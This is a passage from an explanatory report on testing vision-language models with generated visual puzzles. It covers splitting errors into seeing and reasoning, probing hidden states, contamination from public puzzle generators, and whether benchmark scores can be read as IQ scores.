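When GPT-4o wrote the image descriptions for ACRE and the weaker LLaVA-1.5 reasoned from them, the score rose to 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires when another model described the images.

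Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. For Mini-ARC, they did this with 50 puzzles:

| | Solved directly | Described first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Error in seeing | 39 | 24 |
| Error in reasoning | 5 | 13 |

When GPT-4o solved the puzzles directly, it made far more errors in seeing than in reasoning. But counting only the earliest error hides any later ones. With descriptions, the model made 15 fewer errors in seeing but gave only seven more correct answers, because errors in reasoning rose by eight. So we can't conclude from the 39 errors in seeing that a model with perfect vision would have solved 39 more puzzles. On 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles, the model with descriptions made about as many errors in seeing (13) as in reasoning (14).

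These samples are small, and the models were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. Only 37 errors were left on Mini-ARC after the descriptions, so the share that came from failing to see (65%) has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from the descriptions must come from seeing the images better, since each image is described alone. This goes too far, because a description can do part of the reasoning even without comparing images. They told the model to look for features such as objects, colours and shapes. If a matrix cell holds a shaded triangle and a plain square, describing it as "one shaded shape and one plain shape" already suggests matching the cells by shading. The two-stage method also lets the model write more before it answers, which might help by itself.

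A designer can reduce this problem by fixing the format of the descriptions. For a matrix puzzle, the model could fill in every attribute of every cell, including the irrelevant ones, so that the description doesn't favour any particular rule.

### What VRIQ found

*VRIQ*, the mixed collection of visual puzzles, has the most detailed comparison of descriptions and answers for recent models. Its 2026 revision has 1,391 four-option items, 788 with abstract shapes and 603 with pictures of real things such as frogs and logs. Twenty people answered 300 of the questions between them.

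| Abstract puzzles | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 85.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% | 35.2% |
| Figure rotation | 93.3% | 84.8% | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Matrix prediction | 88.3% | 80.1% | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| Odd one out | 91.7% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 30.2% |
| Sequence completion | 93.3% | 79.7% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Average | 90.3% | 70.9% | 47.0% | 41.3% |

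Seventeen older or smaller models averaged 26.8%, barely above guessing. On puzzles with pictures of real things, the three newest models ranked in the reverse order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 78.2%, Claude Opus 5 76.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.0%. People averaged 97.7%. The two sets contain different puzzles, so we can't attribute the change in order to the pictures alone.

Some failures may have come from the test setup rather than from the models' ability to see or reason. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, but the script limited the other models the team used over the internet to 1,024. A model that reached its limit before answering would be marked wrong, so Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be better at these puzzles than their scores suggest. The team also shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, or 500 by 500 for a square one, which could hide small details.

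To study why models make errors, the team chose 209 puzzles that use pictures of real things and that a person could describe fully in words without giving away the rule. Five models had to describe each puzzle, then reason and answer, all in one reply. GPT-5.2 judged each description against one that people had checked, and its verdicts matched those of human judges 92.8% of the time.

The total score then splits into two parts:

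share correct = (share described correctly × share of those answered correctly) + (share described wrongly × share of those answered correctly)

GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, described 177 of the 209 items correctly (84.7%) and solved 156 of those (88.1%). It described the other 32 wrongly (15.3%) and solved 28 of those (87.5%). The formula gives 0.847 × 0.881 + 0.153 × 0.875 = 0.880, which matches its total score of 88.0%.

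| Model | Solved after a correct description | Solved after a wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |

*VRIQ* emphasises the left-hand column. Even the strongest models gave wrong answers to about 9 to 12% of the items they had described correctly. This is good evidence of failures in reasoning, though not perfect, because the judge allowed small omissions in the descriptions and the missing detail might be the one that mattered.

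More surprisingly, the right-hand column, which follows from the team's counts, shows that a wrong description made almost no difference to whether the two newest models answered correctly. Mistakes by the judge can't explain all of this. The judge and the human judges disagreed about 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions. Even if all 17 were correct, 15 wrong descriptions would remain, and the model would have solved at least 11 of those puzzles. Some of the errors may have concerned details that the rule didn't use. The team also warns that the model may have worked out the answer in hidden reasoning before it wrote the description. For these models, a wrong description is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to see what it needed.

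The cause of errors also depends on the puzzles. GPT-4o described 92% of these items correctly, but most of its Mini-ARC errors came from misperceiving the puzzle. A frog or a tadpole is easier to name than a pattern of coloured cells. The 209 items are also much easier for some models than the abstract ones. Claude Opus 5 solved 90.8% of the matrix puzzles in this subset but 46.1% of the abstract matrix puzzles. So the diagnosis covers items that the model seldom fails and doesn't explain most of its failures.

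Three of the weaker models scored higher on every kind of puzzle in the subset when given the checked descriptions along with the images. LLaVA-1.6 gained 41.7 percentage points on sequences. GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still missed about 10 to 17% of the items, which again suggests that most of its remaining errors were not failures to see.

The team also gave OpenAI's o3 a tool for cropping, enlarging and rotating images and running code. Its average score rose from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract puzzles and from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles with real objects. Because the tool lets a model calculate as well as look, better seeing may not explain all of the gain. In one puzzle, o3 counted stacks of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs, then claimed they followed the Fibonacci sequence, which goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. It also miscounted the logs in the answer options, so it made errors in both reasoning and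 seeing.

Some newer models do much better on spatial tasks, so the VRIQ percentages shouldn't be taken as describing the newest models. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, where people scored 95.8%, and 89.6% on tasks with three-dimensional scenes or several views. Visual logic puzzles left more room for improvement. These scores are totals for broad groups of tests, so they can't separate errors in seeing from errors in reasoning.

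### Reading information from inside the model

When a model processes a picture, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Researchers can train a simple formula, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict a known fact about the picture, such as whether the red dots are to the left or right of the blue ones. If the probe is right about new pictures, the hidden states must contain that information in some form.

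Researchers can look for where information gets lost by training probes at different layers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with the positions of points in scatter plots. If a probe can't find the positions in the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, the failure is in seeing. If the positions are there but the language model doesn't pick them up, the failure is one of extraction, in the paper's terms.

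Four open models answered Sophon's questions at about chance level, yet probes that Gazak and colleagues applied to the models' vision encoders identified the correct direction 83 to 85% of the time. Probes on the language models could tell left from right 80 to 86% of the time, even at the last layer before the answer. One of the four, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions.

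For comparison, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 77% and 83% on Sophon, and people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of its eight main kinds of question. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the open models have the spatial information but fail to use it in their answers. A little extra training on Sophon items raised their scores a lot, which supports this conclusion. *CueClash* (2026) similarly reports that, on a different task, a probe recovered far more information from a model than the map the model drew showed.

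A probe can correctly decode information that the model never uses. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) notes this about its own probes and intervenes in the model to test separately whether it uses the information. If changing the relevant hidden states changes the answer, the model was probably using them.

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. A formula can tell which way a pattern has moved by subtracting the average position of the blue dots from that of the red ones. A probe could therefore find the answer even if the model had only recorded where the dots were and never compared the colours. Rotation is harder to detect this way because it can leave the averages almost unchanged, and the solver has to match individual dots. The encoder probes did much worse on rotation (57 to 78%) than on shifts and changes of size (97 to 100%), which fits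 this explanation. Sophon's probes are thus convincing evidence that the models saw where the dots were, but weaker evidence that they had worked out the answer.

Controls make probe results easier to interpret. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares probes on models trained on images with probes on text-only models, using a task about counting shapes from text. Both sets of probes did better than chance, and about equally well, so the result gave no evidence that training on images had improved the models' internal representations. The paper also trains probes on a model with random weights, to measure how well a probe could do without anything the model had learned.

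Probing requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't use it on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. They can instead compare what the model writes before answering with its final answer. Gazak and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to describe each picture first. Its description mentioned the correct direction 84% of the time, but in a third of those cases its final answer was different. However, a description such as "the blue dots are to the left, and the red dots are to the right" mentions both directions, so mentioning the correct one is weak evidence that the model had identified it as the answer.

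### Using the methods together on generated items

Since each method has its own weakness, it makes sense to use several on the same items. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 matrix puzzles from many templates and gives a model each one in three ways, with these invented results:

| What the model receives and does | Success |
|---|---|
| Picture, solve the puzzle | 58% |
| Picture, list the contents of all eight cells | 72% |
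| Table of values as text, solve the puzzle | 90% |

If every misread cell led to a wrong answer, and the reasoning were equally hard from text and from the picture, the model should solve 0.72 × 0.90 ≈ 65% of the puzzles from the picture. Its errors would then divide into 10 percentage points for reasoning, 25 for seeing and 7 unexplained. The model might lose the last 7 points because it reads less accurately while solving, or because it fails to use what it has seen, as in Sophon.

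Both assumptions are doubtful, so the tester should treat the division as an estimate. A version with both the picture and the table would help check that estimate. If the model scores 90% with the table alone but only 80% with both, the picture is distracting it, as seems to have happened in Spatial-Gym.

This works less well for rotation and folding. *VRIQ* left its rotation and three-dimensional puzzles out of the 209 because describing them in words would lose information or give away the required turn. A generator can list the exact position of every cube in a block figure, but the list includes cubes hidden in the picture and turns mental rotation into arithmetic. A vaguer description, such as "an arm with three bends", doesn't distinguish the figure from its mirror image.

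The tester can vary how much reasoning these puzzles require without changing their form. In a rotation test, some pairs can have no rotation, so the model only has to tell a figure from its mirror image. If it does well on those pairs but gets worse as the angle grows, it can see the figures and probably has trouble turning them. In a folding test, the program has the position of every hole after each unfolding, so the tester can ask for the positions one step at a time and find the first step the model gets wrong.

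## Is a fresh puzzle from a known generator really new?

A new seed can produce a picture that no model has encountered, but a model trained on the generator's puzzles may already have learned every rule the picture could contain. This differs from the worry with a published test, which is that a model has memorised particular answers.

### Three kinds of new puzzle

A generated puzzle can be new in three ways:

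- It can have a new seed, with the same rules but different values.
- It can have a new combination of known rules and attributes, such as a progression in size when the practice items only had progressions in number.
- It can have a new rule, such as addition in a generator that never used addition before.

Suppose a generator always uses the three rules behind the matrix whose answer was five black squares. The number of shapes rises steadily along each row, each row has a circle, a square and a triangle cell, and the colour stays the same within a row. The bottom row starts with three black triangles and four black circles. After thousands of practice items, a system could fill the gap from those two cells alone:

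- Number: double the middle number and subtract the left one, so 2 × 4 − 3 = 5.
- Shape: use the one that is still missing, a square.
- Colour: copy the neighbouring cell, so black.

This recipe works for every seed, and it never uses the top two rows, where a person would find the rules. It fails when the rules change. If the shape stays the same along a row and the colours are all different, the recipe gets both wrong. If the generator gains an addition rule and the rows are 1, 2, 3; 3, 1, 4; and 2, 3, ?, the right answer is 5, but the recipe gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

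A tester can look for such recipes by hiding the top two rows. A person might still guess five, but would have no particular reason to expect squares. If a model still gets most of its original score with those rows hidden, it has probably learned the generator.

### High scores on new seeds

*The IQ of Neural Networks* (Hoshen and Werman, 2017) describes one of the earliest networks to do well on generated puzzles of this sort. Each puzzle showed two pictures, such as a triangle and the same triangle turned by some angle, and the network had to choose which of four options came next. Hoshen and Werman trained the network on 100,000 generated examples and tested it on 1,000 more made with the same rules.

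The result is often given as 97%, as in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020). That is the average score of seven networks, each trained and tested on only one kind of change. The single network that had to handle all seven kinds scored 92.8%. Stabinger and colleagues warn that memorisation could explain the high scores, because it is hard to judge how varied the 100,000 examples were. Even without memorising any pictures, a network could have learned a separate procedure for each kind of change.

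Hoshen and Werman also tested their network on 40 questions from real Israeli intelligence tests, and it got 38 right. This shows that its skill carried over to pictures someone else had drawn. But most of the questions involved reflection or addition, which the network had been trained on, and the team had studied real tests when designing the generator. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the network would handle new rules.

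### What happened when PGM withheld combinations

DeepMind designed PGM, a large collection of generated matrices, to test this. A network of the same general type as Hoshen and Werman's scored only 33.0% on it, and another network scored 22.4% when given only the answer options. The best network scored 62.6%.

Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of PGM. In most of them, every test item contains something that no training item has, which researchers call held-out material. The table shows how accurate their best network was on familiar items, which differed from the training items only in their seed, and on the test items. Guessing would give 12.5%. A triple is one relation applied to one attribute of shapes or lines.

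| What is new in the test items | Familiar items | Test items | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 |
| Sizes or greys in between the practised ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 |
| Pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 |
| Triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 |
| Any rule on line type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 |
| Any rule on shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 |
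| Sizes or greys beyond the practised range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 |

The drops are more informative than the test scores, because some versions have harder items than others. A new seed made almost no difference. The network had some success when familiar triples appeared in new combinations, but it scored close to chance when a familiar relation governed an attribute in a way it had not been trained on. For instance, after training on rules for line colour, it scored exactly at chance on rules for shape colour. Barrett and colleagues think a person who could apply XOR to line colours could almost certainly apply it to shape colours too, though they report no human scores for these versions.

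The largest drop came with familiar rules but sizes and greys outside the network's training range. The network may have failed to read these values, so this version partly tests perception.

Training the network to name the rules as well as choose an answer raised its score on new pairs of familiar triples from 41.9% to 56.3%. Its score on new triples barely changed, rising from 19.0% to 20.1%.

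None of the eight versions is designed to withhold a whole relation, such as XOR, so PGM thoroughly tests new combinations but not new rules.

### A-I-RAVEN's ten versions

Małkiński and Mańdziuk applied the idea to I-RAVEN, the repaired version of RAVEN, and tested 13 networks, most of them newer than PGM. In each of A-I-RAVEN's ten versions, one or two attributes follow a single rule throughout training and other rules in the test. For example, size might stay constant along every row in training but follow a progression, arithmetic or distribution-of-three rule in the test.

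The table shows the results for SCL, a small network that had the best average. It scored 83.4% on ordinary I-RAVEN.

| Held-out attribute | Its rule in training | Familiar items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or number | constant | 94.7% | 76.7% |
| Size | constant | 94.0% | 65.6% |
| Colour | constant | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| Shape type | constant | 95.9% | 49.5% |
| Colour and size | constant | 94.2% | 40.8% |
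| Size and shape type | constant | 97.2% | 33.5% |
| Colour and shape type | constant | 96.4% | 32.0% |
| Colour | progression | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour | distribution of three | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Colour | arithmetic | 85.0% | 60.0% |

These scores look much better than PGM's, but some of the difference comes from the design of the answer options. I-RAVEN's eight options use two values for each of three attributes. A network that could solve for every attribute except the held-out one could narrow the options to two and be right half the time by guessing. With two held-out attributes, it could be right a quarter of the time. SCL's 49.5% on shape type is therefore consistent with the network having learned nothing about the new use of the rule.

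The 76.7% for position is also inflated. In four of RAVEN's seven arrangements, the shapes can't change position or number, so those test items contain nothing new.

A-I-RAVEN doesn't test new rules either, because all four of its rules appear in training. Both sets of results come from networks trained only on one generator's output. A vision-language model is trained on far more varied material, so it may do much better on a new combination, but its developers may also have trained it on the generator's puzzles.

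### A public generator is also a source of training data

Anyone who downloads a generator can make unlimited practice items, all with correct answers. Practising on them can inflate a score. For example, the video model gained about 20 points from practising on a test's templates, even without the video. Sophon, the test with blue and red dots, is a more interesting case because the practice may have taught a real skill.

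Gazak and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on Sophon items. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

| Practice items | Score on Sophon |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| 500 | 78.7% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% |
| 10,000 | 89.2% |

Practice on 500 items raised a small model's score by 24 points, even though no test item had appeared in training. The practice items used seed 100 and the test items used seeds 42 to 44. The gain brought the small model level with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored between 77% and 83% without this practice.

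### Did practice release an ability or teach the generator?

Gazak and colleagues argue that practice only taught the small models to use visual information they already encoded. Their probes on the vision encoder support this, since the results changed by less than one point after 1,000 practice items. Also, 500 examples would probably be too few to teach a model to detect positions from scratch.

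Some of the skill carried over to different items. Training Qwen only on polar grids, which use angles and distances from a centre, raised its score on ordinary square grids from 55.4% to 77.6%. Changing the dots to squares or triangles made little difference to most of the trained models' scores.

Other results suggest that the model learned the generator. Practice only on square grids raised the score on square grids to 93.0% but left the score on polar grids at 51.7%, about where it started. On polar questions about direction, accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because the model kept answering with words for square grids. New colours lowered trained models' scores by 11 to 30 points, although colour doesn't affect which way a pattern has moved. After 1,000 practice items about rotation alone, Qwen still scored at about chance on rotation questions.

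Evidence from outside Sophon is limited. After 1,000 items, Qwen's score on BLINK Spatial, a test with real photographs, rose from 88.8% to 93.2%. But that test has only 143 questions, so the gain is about six more correct answers. The score was also lower after 5,000 items than after 1,000.

Assouel, Bar and colleagues (2026) found stronger transfer in *PGT*. They drew boxes and dots on training photographs and added generated questions, such as whether a green box was above a red one. One model's score on What's Up, a test about where objects are in photographs, rose from 75.9% to 95.9%. The test's questions cover similar relations, so practice on the question type may explain part of the gain. But four models also gained 8 to 10 points on a test of depth and distance, even though all the generated tasks were two-dimensional. So generated puzzles can teach skills that are useful on other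 tasks.

The two explanations of Sophon are compatible. The model could probably already detect shifts and changes of size before training, and training taught it to use that information to answer puzzles, mostly for the kinds of picture it was trained on. Its 80.2% score does not show that the small model became as good at spatial reasoning as the frontier models with similar scores. Testing that would require held-out colours, grids and transformations as well as new seeds.

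### Private seeds, private rules and new releases

Keeping the seeds private is the easiest defence. It stops a model from memorising the test items, and a tester can make a new set whenever the old one leaks. Gazak and colleagues' policy is to use fresh seeds if the current ones end up in training data. But their experiment shows that this does little to protect the test from a model that has trained on other puzzles from the same generator.

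Keeping some rules private is a much stronger defence, because practice on the public generator can't include them. The tester could write 20 rules, publish ten chosen at random and keep the rest private. If people find both groups equally hard but a model does much worse on the private rules, the model has probably benefited from practice on the public ones. This comparison will be rough, because if a model either can or can't apply a given rule, ten private rules give no more information than ten independent items. At 50% correct, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 31 points.

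A private rule also has to differ in substance from the existing rules. If a generator already has XOR, adding a "distribution of two" rule changes almost nothing, because the two rules are equivalent.

Private rules don't stay private, because a commercial model's developer receives the images during the test. A tester can add rules at each release and publish the old ones, so that each release is new for models trained before it came out. But a lower score on a new release could mean either that the new rules are harder or that the model had practised the old ones, so some items should stay the same across releases.

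New rules may also lose their novelty quickly. Małkiński and Mańdziuk added a pattern of lines to I-RAVEN and trained networks on only a 64th of the new training set, about 650 puzzles. One network, DRNet, scored 26.1% when trained only on these puzzles and 76.7% when it had first been trained on I-RAVEN. Once a few hundred examples of a new release are public, a system trained on the previous release may need little more training.

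### Hand-made private tasks

ARC-AGI, which François Chollet started in 2019, is a series of handmade coloured-grid puzzles, some of which are kept hidden. Each puzzle has its own rule, as Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, but every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles in the first version also appears in the training puzzles. The hidden puzzles are therefore closer to new combinations of familiar concepts than to entirely new rules, although the combinations are far more varied than PGM's.

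The generators RE-ARC and ARC-GEN both have a separate program for each of the 400 public training tasks in the first version of ARC. Each program makes new grids that follow its task's rule, so the generators provide plenty of practice but no new rules.

Hiding the tasks has not kept ARC-AGI difficult. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results released on December 4, 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winning system probably did not score this high by remembering answers, because it ran offline on a hidden test set (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

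Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, in which AI agents write and test small programs that transform the grids, while another agent inspects and revises the results. The entry scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its method is much closer to finding an unfamiliar rule than the recipe for five black squares is. But competitors can practise on public puzzles in the same style, so the high scores don't show how well these systems would handle a different kind of puzzle.

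The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model with the standard test software. With a different setup, it scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. So even when the tasks are hidden, the score can depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to them.

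Writing tasks by hand also limits how precisely scores can be measured, because it produces few tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) gives a total of 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If one score used all of them, the 95% confidence interval at 50% correct would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points.

### Openness or secrecy?

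Secrecy keeps puzzles new, but it also hides mistakes. Outside teams found the flaw in RAVEN's answer options because they had the dataset and could train networks on it. If RAVEN had been private, researchers might still be treating scores on it as evidence of reasoning. A private rule can also have a flaw that nobody outside the project knows about, such as allowing two equally simple answers.

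A tester can keep the seed secret during the test without losing much openness. Before the test, the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the seed, a short code that anyone can later check against the seed but can't use to work it out. After the test, the tester publishes the seed itself, so others can rebuild every item and confirm that the tester didn't try several seeds and keep the most convenient one after seeing the scores.

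When some rules are private, other researchers have to trust the tester more. The tester can publish the drawing routine, the checker and most of the rules, and ask a few outside reviewers to solve items made with the private ones. Once the test is over, the tester can publish those rules too and write new ones for the next release. Other researchers could then check every score, though not on the day it comes out.

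A single average score would hide the difference between practice and reasoning. A model might score 95% on new seeds, 70% on new combinations and 40% on new rules. The 95% would mainly show that the model can apply rules it may have practised, and the 40% would be the best estimate of how often it can find a rule itself.

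## Does the score mean what an IQ score means?

For models, there isn't enough evidence to say that it does. Someone who wants to read a score on generated puzzles as an IQ has to argue that:

1. the generated puzzles have the same structure as the published ones;
2. people find them equally hard;
3. the people who do best on one set also do best on the other;
4. the puzzles measure the same ability in a model as in a person.

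The shared structure is the easiest to establish, because many generators start from Carpenter and colleagues' list of Raven's rules. There is also fairly good evidence, for a few generators, about how hard the puzzles are for people. The claim about models is the weakest, and testing people cannot establish it.

### Are the puzzles equally hard for people?

Wang and Su checked this for their own program with 24 volunteers from their university, ranging from undergraduates to faculty. They used 44 puzzles from Raven's Advanced test and 200 generated ones with similar numbers and types of rules. Each volunteer had 30 minutes for 30 randomly chosen Raven's puzzles and another 30 minutes for 30 randomly chosen generated ones. Half started with Raven's.

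Wang and Su call the two sets "statistically indistinguishable", which sounds as if they looked for a difference and found none. With 24 people, that would have meant little, because if the generated two-rule puzzles had caused 5 percentage points more errors than Raven's, a standard test on their data would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time.

They actually ran an equivalence test, which is a better method. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and the two sets pass only if the data rule out anything larger. To set the margins, Wang and Su split each volunteer's Raven's puzzles into two random halves and calculated how wide a margin the halves needed to pass as equivalent to each other. The generated puzzles then passed by the same standard. The test statistics imply these differences in error rate, in percentage points:

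| Rules per puzzle | Margin | Difference found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.9 | 0.2 | ±7 |
| Two | 13.9 | 4.5 | ±7 |
| Three | 24.2 | 1.9 | ±12 |

The margin for three rules is too wide. Two sets would count as equally hard even if people got 40% of one wrong and 60% of the other. The margin is this wide partly because Raven's test has only five three-rule puzzles, so each half typically contained one or two.

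But the differences were small. The study is decent evidence that the two sets are about equally hard on average for people at a university, though a gap of 10 points on the harder puzzles is still possible. The Sandia team's comparison supports the same conclusion.

### Do the same people do well on both?

Two tests can be equally hard on average and still favour different people. Busier pictures can change who scores higher, as in the example of Anna and Ben.

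All of Wang and Su's volunteers took both sets, so the data could have shown whether the same people did well on each, but the paper compares only error rates. The sample was too small for a precise answer anyway. With 24 people, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.91.

The HeiQ, a newer matrix test for people, correlates with Raven's at 0.81. This is high for two different tests, because chance errors in both scores lower the correlation. If each test has a reliability of 0.85, meaning that two equally good versions of it would correlate at 0.85, then the correlation without measurement error would be 0.81/√(0.85 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95. The tests would then be measuring almost the same thing.

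A correlation of 0.81 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person's score. If both tests use the IQ scale, people who score 120 on one will average about 116 on the other, and 95% of them will fall between about 99 and 133.

Each generator needs its own evidence of this kind. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* reports that researchers have analysed the Sandia matrices with item response theory, the family of methods that includes the LLTM, and that the results support using the matrices as a test. It also states that AI datasets such as PGM lack this validation, which limits their use for assessing people.

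### How a raw score becomes an IQ

An IQ is a position within a human reference group. The scale has an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15, so in the simplest case:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the group averages 20 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5, someone with 30 correct answers has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the group.

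This conversion works only for the same puzzles under the same conditions. Mensa Norway gives people 25 minutes for its 35 puzzles. With unlimited time, people would get more right, so the same raw score would convert to a lower IQ. A model doesn't have that time limit. For newly generated puzzles, a tester would have to recruit a new reference group, or have some people take both the old and new puzzles and match the scores that fall at the same percentile.

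Norms are also rough at the top of the scale because few people score that high. In a reference group of 1,000, about eight would have an IQ above 136 and only one or two above 145. Mensa Norway's online test only reports scores from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway doesn't consider it a substitute for a professional test.

### Public and unpublished puzzles

Tracking AI, the website that tests models on both Mensa Norway's public puzzles and an unpublished set, has two versions of each test. In the ordinary version, the model reads a description of each puzzle in words. In the vision version, it receives the picture. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives these results from April 2025:

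| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, images | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

Contamination is the obvious explanation for o3's 20-point drop, because the public puzzles had been on the web for years, but the unpublished test may also be harder, or its scores may convert to IQ differently. CryptoSlate criticises the site for not being open about this conversion and for giving no margins of error.

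The results for o1 Pro are hard to explain by contamination alone. It did 15 points better on the public test than on the unpublished one when it read descriptions, but 11 points worse when it saw the pictures. Perhaps the unpublished pictures are easier to see, or the descriptions of the public puzzles give more help. If the same group of people took both tests and scored the same on each, but o3 still did much worse on the unpublished one, contamination would be a more convincing explanation.

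### Words and pictures

A more basic problem with treating a text score as an IQ is that the people in the reference group looked at pictures. Whoever writes the text description has already identified the shapes and decided which details to mention, which a person taking the test has to do alone. Only the image score is close to a like-for-like comparison with human scores.

In 2025, the difference between text-only and image scores was large. The top ten models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a ranking based on Tracking AI's data, were all text-only. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists GPT-4o with a score of 63 when given images. Random guessing gets about the same score on Tracking AI's scale.

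The best models have since closed this gap. In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test, as did the version that received images. Claude 5 Fable came next with 130, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (*AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*, 2026). On the public test, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro share the top score of 145 in Voronoi's 2026 ranking.

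That is the highest score Mensa Norway gives, so the public test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, which can't have come directly from Mensa Norway's scoring. The ceiling also makes it hard to tell whether the best models still gain from having trained on the public puzzles.

### Three models with an IQ of 136

GPT-5.5 has a reported IQ of about 136, the same as o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, but the three numbers come from different procedures. Tracking AI tested o3 on the public puzzles and GPT-5.6 on the unpublished ones. GPT-5.5's number, which appears in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), comes from another website, AI IQ, and isn't based on an IQ test.

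*AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* explains that AI IQ combines 12 benchmarks, including tests of software engineering and advanced mathematics. The site converts the results into IQs using curves that its founder, Shea, designed. Such curves are based on someone's judgement of how impressive a benchmark result is, whereas IQ test norms are based on people's scores.

One of the 12 benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, shows how difficult that judgement is. The benchmark's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). A model's low score therefore depends partly on how they selected the questions, and it's not obvious what IQ that score should correspond to.

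Even GPT-5.6's IQ score of 136 is hard to reconcile with its other results. That score is higher than about 99% of people's, yet people solved more of *VRIQ*'s abstract matrix puzzles than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The shrunken images and small human sample make this comparison rough. But if two matrix tests correlate at 0.81, nearly everyone who scores 136 on one will score above 112 on the other, and very few will score below the average of 100.

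### Does a matrix score predict a model's other abilities?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who is good at matrix puzzles will probably also be above average at vocabulary and arithmetic, though there are many exceptions. This is a large part of why psychologists care about matrix scores, since few people need to complete grids of shapes in daily life.

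These correlations come from studies of people, who have similar brains and learn most things in a similar order. A model learns from a very different mix of text and images, so it may be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find closely related. Testers therefore have to measure the correlations again for models.

So far, models' scores look much more uneven than people's. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports how leading models did on tasks adapted from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test made up of several subtests. The models scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but their overall profile was "profoundly uneven". Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, describes a study in which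 models similarly did very well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles.

A single IQ score is useful for describing a person because most of the person's other scores will be fairly close to it. If a model is at the 98th percentile on one subtest and the 10th on another, the average doesn't describe its performance on either.

### Do VisFactor's tests measure one ability?

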